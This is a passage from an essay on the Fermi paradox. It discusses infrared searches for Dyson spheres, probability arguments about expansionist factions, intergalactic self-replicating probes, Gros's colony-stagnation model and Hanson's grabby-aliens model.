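The best place for a computer also depends on what is scarce. Garrett wants to get the most computation out of each joule, so he puts his computers far from the star. The astronomer Jason Wright has argued that if building material is scarce, a small, hot machine close to the star does more computation for its mass. Civilizations interested in computation could therefore end up at a black hole, at the edge of the galaxy, on the outskirts of a planetary system or close to a star. This is a problem for Smart's hypothesis, in which development leads every civilization to the same place.

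### Looking for the heat

A civilization that computes on a large scale outside a black hole would give off the waste heat that Dyson proposed to look for. It could store energy or beam it away, but Garrett points out that neither method can absorb a star's output indefinitely. Most searches for this heat look for Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors around a star that would turn some of its light into infrared.

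Project Hephaistos has searched about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. In 2024 it announced seven candidates, all small red stars that appeared to give off 7% to 17% of their light as excess infrared. In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined these and three similar stars. They found nothing unusual about the stars themselves and no clear explanation for the infrared.

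Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, have since explained two of the seven. James Webb Space Telescope observations from July and September 2025 showed that the infrared comes from distant galaxies that happen to lie almost exactly behind the stars. The earlier satellite, WISE, could not separate the galaxies from the stars. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that such dusty galaxies are common enough to account for all seven. Corbet mentions another search, from 2024, that produced 54 candidates. A newer case, in *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026), has passed the checks possible with WISE data, but warm dust or another hidden galaxy could still explain it.

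These results provide little evidence about civilizations on their way to transcension. Even if 135 of them gave off this much heat among the galaxy's 200 billion stars, a sample of 5 million stars would have only about a 1 in 300 chance of including one. A civilization that had reached Smart's destination would be even harder to find. At a factor of one million, its heat would lose so much energy on the way out that a 300 K computer would look far colder than the microwave background.

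Searches of whole galaxies are a better test of Smart's claim about failures, because a civilization that stayed in ordinary space might spread and use much of its galaxy's starlight. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) modelled the stars, dust and black holes of 129 nearby galaxies and found no leftover heat. In typical galaxies with little star formation, collectors could be capturing no more than about 0.3% of the starlight. At 95% confidence, fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have collectors capturing a quarter of their starlight. They also describe a 2026 search of about 20,000 galaxies by B.-L. Huang and colleagues, which put the limit at 1.7% to 2.9% of a Milky Way's starlight but excluded the galaxies with the strongest natural infrared.

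Under these limits, Smart's failures would have to be very rare. Suppose every galaxy has had 2.25 billion civilizations, and every failure has had time to spread and capture a quarter of its galaxy's starlight. For fewer than 2.6% of galaxies to contain a failure, fewer than one civilization in about 85 billion could have failed. Failures that used less energy could be more common. But the observations are much easier to explain if there are far fewer civilizations than Smart supposes.

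The cold computers that Ćirković and Bradbury expected could still have gone undetected. The limits from the 129 galaxies apply only to swarms warmer than about 100 K, and Garrett notes that most searches have covered only 100 to 600 K. An earlier search by the astronomer Brian Lacki looked for much colder ones and found nothing in data covering some 3 million galaxies, but it could detect only galaxies that a civilization had enclosed completely. Garrett argues that cold computers need not be faint, because a cold surface must be much larger than a warm one to shed the same heat. At 12 K, it needs about 425 square metres for every watt. He calculates that existing surveys of nearby stars at longer wavelengths could detect about 10²⁰ watts of such heat, which is several million times humanity's present energy use but less than a millionth of the Sun's output.

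## Whether one expansionist faction is enough

Hart rejected contemplation because every civilization would have to share it, and the same objection applies to simulated worlds, boredom and transcension. Its force depends on how many groups could have broken ranks. An expansionist faction is any group within a civilization that is willing and able to settle other stars or send self-replicating probes. Suppose the galaxy has had N civilizations, each with k factions that could act on their own, and each faction independently has a chance q of expanding. The chance that none of them does, which would leave the sky empty, is

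(1 − q)^(Nk) ≈ exp(−qNk)

Nobody knows any of these numbers, but an example shows how they combine. If there were 1,000 civilizations with 10 factions each, and each faction had a probability q = 0.001 of being expansionist, the galaxy would produce ten expansionist factions on average. The chance of it producing none would be about 0.00005. In this example, even though 99.9% of factions stay at home, their preference for home doesn't explain the silence. q would have to be about 0.00007 to give an even chance of no expansionist factions.

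The calculation assumes that factions decide independently. Suppose instead that there is a probability c that some common cause keeps every civilization at home. The chance of an empty sky becomes

c + (1 − c) × exp(−qNk)

This chance can't fall below c, however many civilizations there are. If c is 0.1, the chance is about 10% rather than 0.005%. The objection therefore defeats explanations based on a mere tendency to stay at home, but not those based on a common cause.

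An empty sky is still poor evidence that a common cause exists. A galaxy with no other civilizations is certain to look empty, while the crowded galaxy in the example has only a 10% chance of looking that way. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should give the crowded galaxy a probability of about 9% after seeing an empty sky. Justifying a higher probability would take a separate reason to believe in the common cause.

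### Arrivals from other galaxies

Expansionist factions might also have come from other galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilization could send self-replicating probes between galaxies. It would dismantle a planet such as Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors, and use their power to launch probes directly at every galaxy within reach. The part of each probe that copies itself might weigh only 30 grams, but a probe carrying enough fission rockets to brake from half the speed of light would weigh 35 tonnes at launch.

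The most energy-intensive option Armstrong and Sandberg consider, launching about 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes, would take six hours of the Sun's output. With a much more conservative 500-tonne replicator, it would take 11,400 years of that output. They point out that a civilization could spend nearly all its energy on its own amusement and still have enough for the launch. So even in a society absorbed in simulated worlds, one group with a small share of the power supply could launch the probes.

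They then reversed the calculation to count the galaxies from which probes could have reached us by now. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from about 2.6 million galaxies. Probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed could have come from 388 million. If each of the 2.6 million galaxies had 1,000 civilizations with ten factions each, q would have to be below about one in 26 billion for us to expect no visitors. Here q is the chance that a faction crosses between galaxies. That is presumably smaller than its chance of going to the next star, but it would have to be smaller by a very large factor.

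The engineering is less certain than the arithmetic. Armstrong and Sandberg say the weakest points of their probe design are intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency. If space held ten times as many large dust particles as they assume, probes would have trouble getting beyond the small group of galaxies around the Milky Way.

Slower probes would also be enough. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* models expansion as a wave that starts at random in some galaxies and spreads to all the others, while the growth of the universe carries those galaxies farther away. Half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever started a wave moving at a tenth of light speed, or if one in a billion had started a wave moving close to light speed.

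A truly universal common cause would keep every civilization at home no matter how many galaxies we include, but including more galaxies makes such a cause harder to believe in. Armstrong and Sandberg note that it would have to work on every member of every civilization, whatever their values, including civilizations that could never have been in contact with each other. It would also have to work before the first launch.

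### Forbidding departure

A central authority could stop a civilization's factions from acting independently. If each civilization in the illustration makes a single decision, with the same 0.001 chance of choosing to expand, k falls from 10 to 1 and the chance of an empty sky rises from 0.00005 to 37%. This greatly helps the stay-at-home view, but the gain disappears once other galaxies are included. The authority would also have to exist before anyone could launch a probe, and it would have to stay in control for as long as the civilization lasts.

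Enforcement is hard because a fugitive needs only a few probes and a head start. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group leaving at close to light speed, towards the edge of the reachable universe, might be impossible to catch by the time anyone noticed which way it went. They conclude that the surest way to prevent escape is to get everywhere first. An authority that wanted to keep everyone at home would therefore expand itself, sending out "police probes" to stop anyone from settling, even if it had no other use for the territory.

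Police probes could still explain the silence. They might sit unnoticed in every planetary system and hold back younger civilizations too, which would require only a single decision by one early civilization. The galaxy would then be quiet because that civilization had already occupied it, so this explanation belongs with the zoo hypothesis rather than with the idea that civilizations lose interest in spreading.

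### Colonies that lose interest

The physicist Claudius Gros, in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe* (2005), allows civilizations to expand but drops the assumption that their colonies inherit the urge to do so. He divides civilizations, counting each colony as one, into an expanding population E and a stagnant population S. Their numbers change at the rates

dE/dt = (g − e_E − c_E)E + c_S S + b_E

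dS/dt = c_E E − (e_S + c_S)S + b_S

Here g is the rate at which an expanding civilization founds colonies. The two e terms are extinction rates, and the two b terms are the rates at which new civilizations arise independently. Expanding civilizations lose interest in expanding at rate c_E, and stagnant ones regain it at rate c_S. Gros says Fermi's question tacitly sets both c_E and c_S to zero. If c_E is large enough, the total settles at a stable level, and the galaxy could contain many civilizations without filling up.

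The equations give an exact condition for this. Growth stops only if

g < e_E + c_E × e_S/(e_S + c_S)

In words, a colony must found fewer than one new colony on average over its whole life, including any later periods of expansion. The fraction on the right is the chance that a stagnant colony dies out before its interest returns. Suppose an expanding colony founds another every 10,000 years, but loses interest after 5,000 years on average and doesn't die out while it is expanding. If it never recovers, it founds half a colony on average and the population shrinks. If half of the stagnant colonies recover before they die out, the average rises to one and the population stops shrinking. Stagnant colonies that lived forever and occasionally resumed expanding would eventually fill the galaxy, so Gros's solution works badly for contented civilizations that last a very long time.

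Gros accepts that a few exceptional civilizations might remain committed to expansion forever. He argues that they would do little harm, because their colonies would not share the commitment and the number of colonies would grow only in proportion to time. At one new colony every 1,000 years, the fastest pace he mentions, such a civilization would found 10 million colonies in 10 billion years, or one for every 20,000 stars in the galaxy.

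This limit depends on sending out colonies one at a time. Armstrong and Sandberg's civilization launches probes to all its target galaxies almost at once, and the probes that arrive in each galaxy send out new probes to its stars in the same way. They reach nearly every star within two or three generations, which leaves few chances to lose the urge to expand. A probe also has no culture that could lose interest unless its makers give it one. Gros's argument therefore works well against Hart's case, which involves human settlers, but is much weaker against Tipler's, which involves machines.

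### Rational advisers

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested a new common cause in a 2026 article. He expects civilizations to become too complex for their members to manage, and so to delegate more and more large decisions to AI. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) concludes that a rational AI would turn against galactic expansion if the main motives for it were prestige and romance.

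This argument has some of the features of a common cause, since any civilization that can build self-replicating probes can probably also build capable AI, and might well do so first. But it requires expansion to be irrational whatever a civilization wants. Ivliev replies that rationality depends on goals, and that a civilization might want to preserve its knowledge, insure itself against disaster or study rare living worlds. The same reply applies to factions. A group that wanted to spread its religion across the galaxy could ask its own AI for a plan, and a rational AI that shared the group's goal would provide one.

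Ivliev also argues that the cost would be trivial. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed needs about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a large power station produces in half a day. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. He considers this worthwhile whenever

pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilization without backups, V is the value it places on survival, and c is now the cost of the probes. Because c is so small, almost any concern for survival would justify the programme.

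The inequality leaves out the danger of the probes. Sagan and Newman warned in 1983 that unrestrained self-replicating probes could spread through the galaxy like an infection, and that advanced civilizations might avoid building them. Ivliev answers that a civilization could limit how far they replicate. But a civilization that only wants backups has little reason to continue after the first few thousand, and 100 light-years is a tiny part of the galaxy. His larger figures, of a million to a billion sites within a few million years, require the probes to go on building two or three successors each. Ivliev has shown that a rational civilization might send some probes, which refutes the claim that none would, but it doesn't follow that the probes would reach us.

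The probes Ivliev describes would also be hard to see. He expects them to be small, dormant for long periods and careful around planets with life, so their apparent absence from the solar system is weak evidence that nobody sent any. He still thinks it simpler to suppose that no old civilization near enough to reach us ever got to this stage, because the alternative requires all of them to stay hidden.

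### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors ask what we should observe if some civilizations do expand. They divide aliens into loud civilizations, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they hold, and quiet ones, which lack at least one of these traits. Their model simplifies the loud kind into "grabby" civilizations, which prevent anyone like us from arising in the space they take and expand at a fixed speed until they meet each other.

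The model has three parameters. One is a power, n, the assumed number of "hard steps" in evolution, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. When a planet succeeds, the steps tend to be evenly spaced. Earth is habitable for about 5.4 billion years in all, so the gaps should average 5.4/(n + 1) billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12 or 13 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about 4. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

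Another parameter sets how soon grabby civilizations appear. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by assuming that humanity might produce one within ten million years, and that our date is therefore typical of when they begin. The last parameter is the speed of expansion. If territories grew slowly, many civilizations would see them before the frontier arrived, and most of these territories would look larger than the full Moon. If the frontier moves nearly as fast as light, it arrives soon after it becomes visible, so most civilizations it has not yet reached see an empty sky. Because we see no such territories, Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

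The argument for the model is that it explains why humanity appeared so early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of roughly 2,000. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing advanced life. Nearly all advanced life should then appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of it should arrive after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilizations would explain our early arrival because they would soon fill the universe and prevent advanced life from arising later, so anyone who finds it empty must have been born early. In this model, they already hold 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

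Hanson and colleagues then suppose that grabby civilizations begin as quiet ones, with probability p of making the change. Observations roughly determine the number of grabby civilizations, so a smaller p means more quiet civilizations per grabby one. If a quiet civilization lasts a million years, p must be below about 10⁻⁴ for us to expect that even one other has ever existed in our galaxy, and below about 10⁻⁷ for us to expect one that is active now. These limits assume expansion at the speed of light. At half that speed, the first limit is eight times higher and the second is four times higher.

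In the illustration with ten factions and q = 0.001, p would be about 0.01. Under the grabby model, we would then expect about 0.01 other civilizations in the history of the Milky Way. For the galaxy to have had 1,000 of them, p would need to be about 10⁻⁷. For it to have had Smart's 2.25 billion, civilizations that resist transcension, which he calls very rare failures, would have to be rare enough to make p about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

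Hanson and colleagues' model assumes without proof that some civilizations expand. They support the assumption with the history of life on Earth, where species, cultures and organizations have tended to spread into any territory open to them. Selection has favoured those that did, much as Miller expects it to favour people who resist entertainment. Hanson and colleagues concede that any one civilization may be very unlikely to expand, but argue that even a few that did would have an enormous effect on the universe.

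A low p could mean that most civilizations destroy themselves or that most live happily at home for millions of years. Hanson and colleagues see a low p as bad news for humanity, because many of the futures in which we don't expand are ones in which we can't. It would be much less worrying if most civilizations stayed at home because they were content. The model allows almost every civilization to stay at home, but if p were zero everywhere, there would be no deadline and the model would no longer explain why we arrived so early. Our early arrival may therefore be evidence against a common cause that keeps everyone at home, if it needs explaining at all.

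### Are humans really early?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes the reasoning that led to the model. That reasoning starts from the fact that humans appeared fairly close to the end of Earth's habitable period. The paper offers a testable alternative in which something like humans was a more predictable result of evolution, and became possible only once the Earth had changed enough to suit them. It does not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

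Fewer hard steps would weaken the puzzle but might not remove it. Hanson and colleagues place humanity in the first 1% of advanced life, whatever the other parameters, if small stars are as suitable for life as larger ones and their planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years. A critic who argues for fewer hard steps therefore also has to address the habitability of planets around small stars.

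*Solar Hegemony* (Kipping, 2025) considers why we live so early in the history of stars and why we don't orbit a red dwarf. Stars will shine for about 10 trillion years, and we live in the first 0.1% of that time. More than three quarters of stars are red dwarfs. Our early date and our larger star would both make sense if red dwarfs don't produce observers, or if any planet can produce them only during a limited period. In either case, most of the future that makes us look early would contain no observers.

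Hanson and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They found that it works only if small stars are almost entirely excluded, not just treated as much less suitable. The usual reasons for excluding them, such as violent flares or planets that always turn the same face to their star, assume that advanced life must follow a path close to Earth's. Life on ocean worlds might avoid most of these problems. But by their own figures, if no planet stays habitable for longer than 10 billion years and advanced life requires six hard steps, humanity is within about the first 10% of advanced life to appear. That is only mildly surprising, and it would be a weak reason to believe in grabby civilizations.

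Ivliev objects to a different assumption, that expansion is easy to see. If civilizations spread quietly, we can infer little from the lack of visible frontiers about whether any are on their way. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that if expanding civilizations change their surroundings too subtly for us to have noticed, they can no longer estimate the speed of expansion. They suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders in the sky.

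The wave calculation in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* doesn't use hard steps, so the case that a few expanders could fill the universe survives even if the earliness argument fails. But that case shows only what would happen if somebody expanded. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* also points out a problem with treating our existence as evidence that nobody has. If expansion prevents new observers from arising, then observers like us will always find themselves in places it hasn't reached, even in a universe that is 99.9% full. The 0.00005 in the illustration is the chance that a galaxy stays empty, and it understates the chance that observers will find their own galaxy empty.

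Other galaxies are better evidence in this respect, because a civilization that filled its own galaxy and stopped there would not have prevented us from evolving and observing it. Searches for waste heat have found no such galaxy so far, though they would have missed one full of Ivliev's quiet probes.
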